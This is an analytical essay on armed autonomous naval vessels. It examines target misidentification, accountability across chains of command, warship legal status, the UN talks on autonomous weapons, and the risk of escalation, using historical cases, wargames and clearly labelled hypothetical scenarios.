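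In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports with 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck, but the object is a cardboard cut-out made to fool it. She notes that getting a system to detect when its own readings are untrustworthy may be intractable, and that researchers have compared this to the "frame problem", the old puzzle of how a machine can work out which facts are relevant. The problem is more tractable in some cases, because fog, a failed sensor and a type of ship that the software has never encountered all leave measurable signs. The ferry's passengers, however, may leave no such signs if they are below deck.

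The school's checking software can't fill this gap either. Brutzman's slides include a rule that a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can identify every constraint that comes with it, but they mark the rule as one that "cannot be expressed" in the logic used for checking. The software can therefore confirm that an order tells the vessel to hold fire near other vessels, but not that the vessel can detect a wooden fishing boat at night. Trials could establish that, though only for situations that somebody thought to include. Brutzman and colleagues recommend that navies make uncrewed systems qualify for their missions much as sailors do.

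Narrowing the permission would probably help more than lengthening the list of exceptions. For instance, the commodore could allow the vessel to attack only a boat that has just fired at the tankers while the link is down. This rule would have protected the boat with the ferry passengers, which never fired, but it would also let every real attacker shoot first.

The limits on time and shots don't require the vessel to recognise anything about its target. Even if the software is wrong about every boat it meets that night, the vessel can fire only two missiles, and none after six o'clock.

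## Who is accountable when a vessel changes or continues an attack?

By naval tradition, a captain answers for everything the ship does, including what it does while the captain is asleep. When a vessel sails without a captain, several people share the decisions a captain would have made. If the vessel attacks the wrong ship, each can say that someone else controlled part of the attack.

The tradition of holding captains accountable can be harsh. In the early hours of 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship near Japan, and seven American sailors died. The captain had gone to bed. The officer in charge on the bridge misidentified the other ship, failed to give way, and broke Navy procedure by not calling the captain. The Navy removed the captain from command and charged him anyway, though it later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance.

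In *The Culture of Command*, Pyle (2019), a US Navy lawyer, uses the collision to argue that commanders should answer for machines too. She imagines that the captain had left on an automatic steering system that made the same mistake. She asks why a captain who answers for an unpredictable officer who breaks the rules should answer for less when a more predictable machine fails. She acknowledges the objection that captains shape their officers through training and trust but may have almost no control over how software behaves. She also expects the rule to discourage commanders from using machines when the outcome is uncertain.

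That last point holds if the person who takes the blame also chose to use the machine, as with the captain of the imagined *Fitzgerald*. With an armed uncrewed vessel, the person who takes the blame may not be the one who chose to use it.

### A cargo ship at two in the morning

In a hypothetical case, a petty officer on the commodore's destroyer supervises four armed vessels. She approves an attack on an enemy missile boat that one of them has found, but the boat slips behind an island before the vessel can fire. The vessel's orders allow it to switch to another boat of the same class without new approval, provided it gives her 30 seconds' notice.

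The autonomous vessel finds a second contact, classifies it as a missile boat and sends the notice while the petty officer is answering a request from another vessel. The autonomous vessel fires thirty seconds later. The contact is in fact a small neutral cargo ship, and four of its crew die.

| | What they decided | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | To attack the first boat | Nothing about the second contact until the notice appeared |
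| Lieutenant commanding the division | That one operator could watch four vessels | That operators had missed notices in training |
| Admiral at fleet headquarters | That vessels could switch targets after 30 seconds' notice | That the software had mistaken 1% of civilian ships for missile boats in trials |
| Developer | How the software identifies a missile boat | That the figure for small coasters at night was 8% |
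| State | To buy the vessel and send it to war | Whatever its officials knew between them |

Both error rates are correct. The software got ten of the 1,000 civilian ships in the trials wrong (1%), including four of the 50 coasters it met at night (8%). The developer put the 8% figure in an annex, which the admiral's staff left out of their summary.

Nobody in the table chose to attack the coaster. Whether any of them is accountable depends on what kind of accountability we mean.

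Command discipline is the easiest to apply, because a navy can relieve or reprimand an officer without proving a crime. It could discipline the petty officer for missing the notice, or the lieutenant for giving her four vessels. The *Fitzgerald* precedent suggests disciplining the lieutenant, who commands the unit. But if the lieutenant only trains the crews and maintains the boats, and the commodore directs them in combat, the precedent applies at least as well to the commodore. A navy would have to decide which of them is accountable before the vessels sail.

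A criminal court must also establish what a particular person did and what was in that person's mind. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent to attack them, although some international judges have accepted recklessness. A petty officer who overlooks a message has no such intent. National military law includes lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, that might cover her conduct or the lieutenant's.

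Moral blame can fall on several people at once, in different degrees. The lieutenant knew that operators missed notices and still gave one operator four vessels, so he probably deserves more blame than she does. The developer deserves some for leaving the most important number in an annex, but a civil court might not make the company pay. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects a contractor that followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government didn't. Lawyers could dispute whether including the number in an annex counts as a warning.

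A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is found guilty, and it owes reparation if they break the law. But the coaster's flag state would have to show that the attack was unlawful, and an attack that results from an honest and reasonable mistake may not be.

Even before anyone built an armed USV, these kinds of accountability did not always occur together. The US Navy did not court-martial anyone from the *Vincennes*. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting legal liability. After the Patriot shootdowns, US Central Command found no negligence. An attack on the wrong target by an autonomous vessel could easily end the same way, with a payment but no one found culpable, so it would be unfair to compare autonomous vessels with an ideal in which someone always stands trial.

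### Why command responsibility fits badly

The Navy's tradition, which Pyle calls "responsibility of command", differs from the doctrine of command responsibility in international law. Under that doctrine, a commander is criminally liable if he knew or should have known of his subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. In its most famous case, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death in 1945 for failing to control Japanese troops in the Philippines.

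To use the doctrine against the admiral, a prosecutor would need to show that a subordinate committed a crime, and none did in the case of the coaster. Software can't commit a crime because it isn't a person and has no criminal intent. The petty officer missed a message, which is not a war crime. Under the doctrine, a commander is also expected to punish offenders, and the nearest equivalent for software is to stop using it.

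The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, objects that command responsibility governs relationships between people, and that autonomous machines have no place in the authority and obedience that make up a chain of command. His objection seems right about the criminal doctrine. Pyle's reply works better for the naval tradition, in which a commander is a steward of destructive power and has to control it whatever form it takes. She admits it is unclear how a commander would perform this duty for a machine.

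The doctrine also depends on what the superior knew. The admiral had the power to forbid the switch for every vessel in the fleet but didn't know that the coaster existed. The petty officer had a chance to learn about it in the last 30 seconds, but she couldn't change the rule or her workload. A captain on the bridge would have known about the coaster and had much of the power to forbid the switch.

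The "should have known" standard narrows this gap a little. The admiral could not have known about this attack, but he could have asked how the software performed at night against small ships. If his vessels meet 200 coasters at night each month and the error rate is 8%, the software will mistake about 16 of them for missile boats. If one in ten of those mistakes happens while a vessel is looking for a second target, the permission to switch will lead to one or two attacks on civilians every month.

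An admiral who had read the annex and signed anyway would be in serious trouble, but for his own reckless decision and not for a subordinate's crime. Command responsibility fits badly only when everyone meant to obey the law, and it still covers deliberate misuse. If the lieutenant set the software to attack merchant ships, he would be a war criminal, and if the admiral knew and let him, the admiral would be responsible as his commander.

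Pyle concludes that criminal law, administrative penalties and policy together form an imperfect framework, but one flexible enough for autonomous systems. That conclusion is persuasive about discipline but less reassuring to the coaster's owners, because the navy that sank their ship controls the flexible parts of the framework.

### The responsibility gap and the nearest operator

The best-known argument that nobody may be accountable for an autonomous weapon's attacks is in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article by Sparrow, who later wrote with Lucas about robots at sea. He argues that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. The programmers can't if they warned that the system might attack the wrong target, or if it is too autonomous for them to predict its choices. The officer who sends the machine accepts some risk, but the more the machine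 chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible. The machine can't be held responsible either, because it can't suffer and punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong because nobody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.

Software trained on examples is less predictable than Pyle claims machines are, so we can't rely on predictability to answer this.

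A better reply is that the authoriser is responsible for the foreseeable effects of the permission. A commander who lays mines across a busy shipping lane doesn't choose which ship will hit one, yet few people would excuse him when a ferry sinks. The admiral is in a similar position if he knew, or could easily have found out, that his permission would kill a civilian crew every month or so. Sparrow is right that nobody chose the coaster, but someone can still be to blame for the deaths.

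The reply is weaker for harms that nobody could have foreseen. The missile boat that rescued a ferry's passengers, and in doing so met every condition for an attack, may be such a case. There might then be no one to blame, as sometimes happens when a careful human officer makes a mistake.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies people's relationships with automated systems, has a nearly opposite worry: she expects the wrong person to be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the public blame fell on people who had only limited control over what their automated systems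 did.

Elish's evidence consists of case studies, so it shows how this happens but not how often. Under the *Fitzgerald* tradition, the Navy blames the captain, which should give the petty officer some protection. But if a navy puts lieutenants in charge of uncrewed boats, the blame may stop at the lieutenant, well below the admiral who approved the switch.

Logs can help with both worries. Investigators used the data tapes from the *Vincennes* to correct what the crew remembered. An uncrewed vessel could record far more, including the sensor images, the software version and the second the notice appeared. An investigator could then establish that the petty officer was answering another vessel at the time.

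If the log records only the last few minutes, it will contain an unanswered notice and a missile launch, evidence that makes the operator look responsible. To trace the attack back to the admiral and the developer, an investigator would also need the signed permission, the staffing decision, and the trial results with their annexes. The navy holds most of these, and the company may treat the rest as trade secrets.

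A log also can't determine how much blame each person deserves. It could show that the admiral never opened the annex, but people would still have to decide whether he should have.

### Is there a captain at all?

The law of the sea requires a warship to have an officer in command, so that someone answers for the ship. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry marks that show its nationality, and have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline.

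Whether a vessel is a warship matters because warships are immune from other states' jurisdiction in peacetime, and in war they may attack, stop and search ships, or enforce a blockade. Auxiliaries, such as supply ships with civilian masters, are also immune but have only a supporting role in war. If the vessel that hit the coaster was not a warship, some lawyers would ask whether it had the right to attack even the missile boat.

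Read literally, Article 29's definition of a warship seems to exclude a vessel with no crew. The US Navy's legal handbook, last updated in 2022, avoids this problem by stating that neither the commanding officer nor the crew need be aboard. *The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024), written by two Navy lawyers in a personal capacity, defends that position. It traces the definition to a 1907 Hague convention and argues that its purpose was to put warships under state control and military discipline, not to require people aboard.

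Other commentators want a separate legal category for uncrewed vessels, partly because a "vessel" must obey old rules such as carrying lights. The experts working on the Newport and San Remo manuals are also divided.

The argument from purpose is the stronger one for a vessel under remote control. If an officer on the destroyer can set the vessel's speed and course and decide when it fires, she commands it in most of the ways that mattered in 1907. The argument is less convincing for a vessel that has lost its link.

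Cheema and Sarandinaki extend the argument even to fully autonomous vessels, whose master would be "whoever the state appoints to be the master". She would be responsible for what happens to the vessel, as a captain is when a ship runs aground. This would close the gap on paper, but a state could comply by appointing a junior officer with no say over the software or the rules. She would then be a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions she could not control. In 2023, a working group of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, suggested that the master of an autonomous merchant ship should always have the means to intervene, and that one master might be responsible for several ships at once. Those two ideas may be hard to combine for a warship under attack.

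When the US Navy's test vessels *Ranger* and *Mariner* crossed the Pacific in 2023, a civilian crew was aboard with orders to observe and to interfere only if absolutely necessary. According to news reports cited by Cheema and Sarandinaki, a large red button on the Navy's USVs stops the ship and returns manual control to the person aboard. If a civilian can overrule the officer ashore, it is harder to argue that the officer is in command, and the vessel may be an auxiliary. The Navy would then have to put a commissioned officer in charge before using it in an attack.

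The legal classification of an autonomous vessel may matter less than the amount of debate about it suggests. Cheema and Sarandinaki concede that navies already have wide freedom to use military devices at sea that are not warships. A state is also responsible for what its forces do with a torpedo or a boat, regardless of how the law classifies it.

### The strike of 2 September 2025

People can dispute who made a decision even when no software is involved. On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. A follow-up strike killed people who had survived the first. The administration says all 11 people aboard died.

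About three months later, the White House press secretary said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to carry out the strikes, according to Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat*. She said that Bradley had ordered the second strike and had acted within his authority and the law.

The Washington Post had instead reported that Hegseth gave a verbal order for the strike that killed the survivors. A Pentagon spokesman called the "entire narrative" false. According to Castanet's *Hegseth cites 'fog of war' in defending follow-on strike*, Hegseth said that he had seen no survivors, had not stayed for the rest of the mission, and thought the admiral had "made the right call".

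Two unnamed people told the Associated Press that the Pentagon knew there were survivors and that the second strike was meant to sink the boat. One of them said it was still unclear who had ordered the strikes and whether Hegseth was involved, according to Castanet's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched a follow-on strike*. Admiral Bradley was due to brief members of Congress in a classified session. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley sought advice from Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer at the Joint Special Operations Command, before ordering the second strike.

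None of these accounts is a finding by a court or an independent inquiry. The White House was defending its own side, and the anonymous sources can't be questioned in public.

The legality of the strikes is also in dispute. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Two Democratic senators, Jacky Rosen and Chris Van Hollen, said the strikes might be a war crime. The administration says it is in effect at war with "narco-terrorists". If it was not, the law of war could not have justified even the first strike.

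*Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) describes a later Pentagon report that claims the boat strikes killed no civilians. Government officials called the report "sickening" and a "joke". Even if that claim were true, it would not settle whether the survivors were protected, because the protection of the shipwrecked covers fighters as well as civilians.

If Hegseth's account is accurate, he was much like the admiral in the invented case, who gave a general permission and was absent for the particular decision. But Bradley was present and had time to consult a lawyer, so it is much easier to say whose decision an investigator should examine than it is in the invented case, where the operator of the four vessels had 30 seconds and another request on her screen.

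The episode is also a reason not to expect too much from a human in the loop. A commander, a lawyer and a defence secretary were all involved in the operation, but three months later the public still had conflicting accounts of who gave the order.

### What the UN talks have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to discuss possible elements of an agreement.

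The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* was fairly strong on accountability. It stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must operate autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command. It would also require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of the law. Its limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements resembled those a careful commander might write into an order.

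The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the line about machines but wanted more. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The petty officer's position supports that view, because she was in a human chain of command throughout and it did not help her notice the coaster.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. Their chair said that it still contained measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, explainability,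 or traceability. Reaching Critical Will noted that some participants had already complained in January that earlier language on traceability was missing.

Those omissions matter in the coaster case. A reference to development would have drawn attention to the company that knew about the 8%, and a reference to traceability would have supported keeping a log that traces decisions back to the admiral. A navy can still keep such a log, but it can't cite this text to argue that its rivals should too.

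The report covers the switch to a second target. In an earlier session, whose transcript the United Nations also published, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do. A weapon meets the definition if people have chosen only a class of target and the machine decides which members of that class to attack, but not if people have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The vessel that hit the coaster would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon, even though a person had approved its first target.

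But governments interpret the agreed words differently. At that session, Turkey said references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also said the report should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data, which someone investigating the coaster's sinking might well want. In the later discussion, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

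The treaty's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules on machines that could kill without human control or accountability, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the effort fell short. The conference instead gave experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. They may recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

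Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. Some observers want to move the talks to a forum that doesn't need consensus. That would probably produce a stronger text, but the countries building most of the weapons might not sign it.

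### A legal minimum in the United States

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Some members of Congress would prefer minimum requirements set by law, which only another law could change. A bill that Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced in 2023 would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control". In 2026, the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval alone did not make them law.

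For conventional weapons at sea, whether the vessel could change targets on its own would depend almost entirely on how the rule was worded. If a law required a person to approve each target, the vessel could not legally have switched to the coaster without new approval. A requirement for "meaningful human control" might or might not have prohibited the switch, since the navy could argue that 30 seconds' notice was enough for an operator to intervene. The directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser still, and the admiral's signature a week earlier might satisfy it.

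A law requiring human approval of each target would force a vessel to let even a real missile boat go when its communications were jammed. But it would also make accountability much simpler. An admiral who signed a permission to switch targets without approval would break the law by signing it, and a prosecutor would not need to prove that he knew anything about the coaster.

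## Could these shifts make a naval clash escalate?

After a mistaken attack kills sailors, their state will choose its response long before an inquiry can establish who made the mistake. If it responds with a larger attack, the clash escalates, meaning the fighting intensifies or spreads. Autonomy could make escalation more likely by removing a person who might have held fire, but several other things also have to go wrong before a single attack leads to war.

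In an invented example, two rival navies are at peace near a disputed island. One of them has an armed uncrewed vessel on patrol there, with permission to fire in self-defence. One night a patrol boat from the other navy turns sharply towards the vessel to avoid a fishing net, and four things follow:

1. The vessel's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack.
2. With no officer aboard to hold fire, the vessel shoots and kills twelve of the boat's crew.
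3. Interference has cut the vessel's link, so its headquarters hears about the attack forty minutes later.
4. The other government assumes that somebody ordered the attack and sinks a destroyer in return.

Suppose that with an officer aboard, each step has a one in ten chance of happening, given the steps before it. The whole sequence would then happen in one encounter in 10,000. If there is no officer and nobody else can hold fire, the second step becomes certain and the figure rises to one in 1,000. That is ten times higher but still small for a single encounter, so the overall risk depends heavily on how often the two navies meet.

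The evidence is strongest for the first step, because people and software both misidentified aircraft in the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns. The case for the later steps depends on a few historical cases, some wargames and a lot of conjecture.

### Ten captains and ten copies of one program

Suppose ten captains each see a foreign ship turn towards them, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly opening fire. The chance that all ten fire is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. Now suppose the ten ships are autonomous and their software contains the same faulty rule, which makes them wrongly open fire in 5% of conditions, such as a certain kind of rough sea. If all ten ships are in the same conditions, all ten fire 5% of the time.

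| | Ten captains | Ten vessels with one faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of mistaken attacks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of three or more | 1.2% | 5% |
| Chance of all ten | about one in ten trillion | 5% |

Which fleet is more dangerous depends on how many mistaken attacks the rival would tolerate. If one attack is enough to start a war, the autonomous fleet is eight times safer, because all its mistakes fall on the same few nights. If the rival would accept one or two attacks as accidents but treat three as an offensive, the autonomous fleet is about four times more dangerous. The second assumption seems closer to how governments would react, since ten ships that open fire in the same minute look very much as if they had been ordered to.

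Real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. Captains share training and intelligence reports, so their errors aren't fully independent, and ten vessels with the same software still scan different patches of sea. But an enemy could make the vessels fail together. Panter, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, warns in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* that someone who breaks into one vessel's computers may be able to reach the rest of the fleet through the network. Panter considers such a fleetwide failure a more serious escalation risk than the loss of any single vessel.

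### The submarine B-59

The standard example of an officer on the scene showing restraint comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine carried one nuclear-armed torpedo.

Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and could not reach Moscow. In Orlov's account, translated by the National Security Archive in Washington, Savitsky became furious, ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died themselves. He then consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

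Other accounts differ, and the National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order "controversial". According to Peace News, two other Soviet officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov, agree with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was submerged and then changed his mind. It is less certain that Arkhipov persuaded him, though Peace News says he probably played an important part.

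Arkhipov described a different danger at a Moscow conference in 1997. After the submarine surfaced, American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above its conning tower and fired more than 300 cannon shells, according to his account in the History News Network. Searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. Arkhipov feared that the captain might have dived by instinct, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it. He tried to avoid discussing the nuclear torpedo and his own role, but the National Security Archive reads his account as implicitly confirming that the captain could have used the torpedo that night.

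The sources also disagree about why Savitsky needed anyone's agreement. Peace News presents it as fact that he could not fire without the consent of the other two senior officers. Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes a private pact among the three to decide together if they could not reach Moscow.

In any of these versions, B-59 is weaker support for trusting the captain on the scene than people often assume, because Savitsky was that captain and he gave the dangerous order. Having colleagues beside him and a few minutes to calm down probably helped. Software would not have become furious, but if its instructions had treated depth charges as an attack that justified the torpedo, there would have been no colleague like Arkhipov to consult.

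### Why leaders wanted control in 1962

On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's authorisation. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites this as a tactical decision that nearly led to American strikes on the island's air defences. President Kennedy told his advisers that if anyone fired on more planes, the United States should destroy the missile sites. The officers' decision had worsened a crisis that leaders in both capitals then had to contain.

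Leaders had tried to prevent such decisions. On another Soviet submarine, the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo told the captain, Shumkov, that they could not arm it without headquarters' permission, according to the National Security Archive. In Washington, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara questioned the head of the Navy about how American ships would stop a Soviet vessel, because he worried that a captain following standing procedures could start a war.

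An uncrewed vessel that can't fire without a code from headquarters would give McNamara the central control he wanted. The code requirement would restrain the vessel more reliably than orders restrained Savitsky, who lost his temper. The danger comes from a vessel that has permission to fire but no working link, because neither a cautious leader nor a cautious officer can then intervene.

### Would the other side believe it was an accident?

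In the patrol boat example, headquarters could phone the other government and explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But headquarters would first have to know about the attack, and the other government would have to believe the explanation.

According to Panter, a vessel's behaviour is easier to attribute to its programming when it does more by itself, but it is also harder to tell whether anyone intended a particular action. The rival's designers wrote the rule that made the vessel fire the missile, so the attack was deliberate in that sense, but it was also an accident if nobody intended the vessel to fire in this situation.

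A state's own conduct may also have made its claim of a malfunction harder to believe. In a crisis, a government can make a threat more convincing by giving up its ability to back down. Panter suggests that a vessel nobody can recall would be ideal for this. For example, a state could send one through a blockade and dare the other side to shoot first. It might even pretend that it could not recall a vessel when it could. After months of such claims, other states would have little reason to believe its assurance that a shot was a malfunction. States also use uncrewed vessels for covert harm short of war, which CGSR (2025), a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls "irregular" activity, and denial is part of such activity.

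Outsiders can't readily check the explanation. According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), neither side could readily verify whether the other's vessel was under remote control or what rules it followed when threatened. Its author, the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart, recommends that the United States and China agree on a way for a vessel to signal that its operators have lost control of it. The signal would help in a real accident if it came before the vessel fired, but a state could also send it to disguise a deliberate attack.

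All of this is plausible but still conjecture, because no government has yet had to judge in public whether another state's armed autonomous vessel fired by mistake. Rejecting a claim that an attack was a mistake doesn't always lead to escalation. Iranian officials called the destruction of their airliner in 1988 deliberate, but Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later.

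### What the wargames tested

The most direct evidence that fast machines can cause escalation comes from a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players showed resolve through the settings they chose for their autonomous systems, and the systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

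Together, these two findings suggest that a crisis at sea would be hard to manage. Unlike a player who hears a setting announced across a table, a captain can't see the setting of a vessel five miles away. If the patrol boat slows down and turns on its lights as reassurance, the software may not register the gesture at all.

RAND calls its report exploratory, and one game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is. This limit matters because people often repeat the idea of a "flash war", in which machines escalate faster than anyone can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the argument, which remains mostly theoretical.

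A larger experiment came closer to the patrol boat case. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. A US carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia vessels. Each team learned whether a new AI-enabled weapon had high or low accuracy and whether its crew had a lot of training or little, then set the weapon's rules of engagement. The president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, killing or injuring Chinese militia members. The teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

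The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on what the human teams chose, but China's behaviour did. This is slightly reassuring about escalation to war, because it suggests that leaders respond more to a rival's actions than to the technology involved. It is worrying about delegation, because one would hope experts would set tighter rules for an inaccurate weapon. But the experiment had only about twelve teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The teams also played the side whose weapon had misfired, so the results can't show how the victims would have interpreted the misfire.

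Lamparth and colleagues ran the same game with language models simulating the teams. The simulated teams behaved much the same whether their members were supposed to be pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and their discussions had hardly any real disagreement. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, so this is poor evidence about current software. But it illustrates how ten copies of a program could all make the same error, without the second opinion that Savitsky got from his colleagues.

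Two other war games deal with uncrewed fleets but not with whether autonomy causes escalation. CNAS and the Hoover Institution held one about a future crisis in the South China Sea, in which the United States and China both deployed large uncrewed forces, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The game tested safety rules for these forces, and the experts concluded that the United States should adopt such rules even if China refused. But CNAS concedes that either side might ignore them in a full crisis.

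*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026) describes the most recent game, which explored the use of long-range autonomous submarines around Taiwan. The submarines looked promising for surveillance before a conflict and for swarming attacks in narrow waters, but they were vulnerable in the shallow strait. Panter worries about this kind of surveillance. A navy might send unarmed underwater sensors almost anywhere because they seem harmless, and a rival might conclude that they were tracking the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. The rival would then have a reason to use those missiles before it lost them.

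### Losing a vessel with nobody aboard

Many naval officers assume that uncrewed ships reduce the danger of escalation because nobody dies when one sinks. Lin-Greenberg tested the same idea with aircraft, using seven wargames and 28 people with military experience. In each game, a team of three to five had half an hour to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed plane and the four people in it.

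None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a one in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that had lost a crew. The tone of the discussions also differed, with one officer in a drone group joking about where to bury the survivors and a colonel whose team had lost a crew saying "the gloves are off".

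Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Russia's responses to Turkey in 2015 fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October, but bombed rebels whom Turkey supported after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month.

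Ships may differ from aircraft, and restraint has limits in any case. One of the drone teams threatened to use force if it lost another drone, and Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses. Even though the Saildrone had no crew, American forces destroyed the two Iranian boats that tried to seize it in the Strait of Hormuz.

The main reply is that a target becomes more tempting when attacking it seems safe. Lin-Greenberg accepts this and reports another wargame that supports it. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it before the drone crashed. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* notes that these actions would have broken an agreement between the two countries if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

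Owners may also take more risks. In a 2016 CNAS survey, almost 70% of respondents were willing to send drones into contested territory, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*. Panter compares this to an insured person becoming careless, which economists call moral hazard. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that Lin-Greenberg expects more frequent but generally less intense clashes.

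Whether that makes war more or less likely depends on how much more often rivals attack uncrewed vessels and how much less often those attacks lead to retaliation. Suppose an attack on a crewed ship leads to retaliatory strikes half the time, and an attack on an uncrewed one 5% of the time. Uncrewed vessels then reduce the number of retaliatory strikes unless rivals attack them more than ten times as often. Nobody has good estimates of either figure for ships. Panter complained that there was too little experience to judge. Ukraine's boats and the Corsairs have been in action since then, but in conflicts that were already under way.

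An attacker can also wrongly assume that a ship has no crew. Panter expects navies to keep a few people aboard many "uncrewed" ships for years, as the US Navy did when its test vessels crossed the Pacific in 2023. A rival might sink a ship it thought was empty, kill the sailors aboard, and not be believed when it said it hadn't known they were there.

The evidence for restraint also covers only cases in which an uncrewed vessel is attacked. In the patrol boat example, an uncrewed vessel kills twelve of the other government's sailors. That government's position is much closer to that of the three teams that lost a crew, all of which wanted to strike back.

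A retaliatory strike need not lead to war. Even the teams that wanted strikes mostly looked for targets that would limit further escalation, and Shugart acknowledges that few major wars have started by accident. But he thinks the risk between the United States and China is higher than history suggests. In missile combat, the navy that attacks effectively first tends to win, so a government that believes an attack has begun has a strong incentive to fire everything it can before it loses the chance.

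Shugart's best example of escalation from a misreading involved human crews. In 1964 American sailors in the Gulf of Tonkin, in bad weather and with false radar returns, reported a Vietnamese torpedo boat attack that apparently never happened. The United States used the report to enter the war against North Vietnam directly, and the defence secretary, who appears to have misled Congress about the attack, helped it do so. The false radar returns mattered so much because people in Washington were already inclined to fight.
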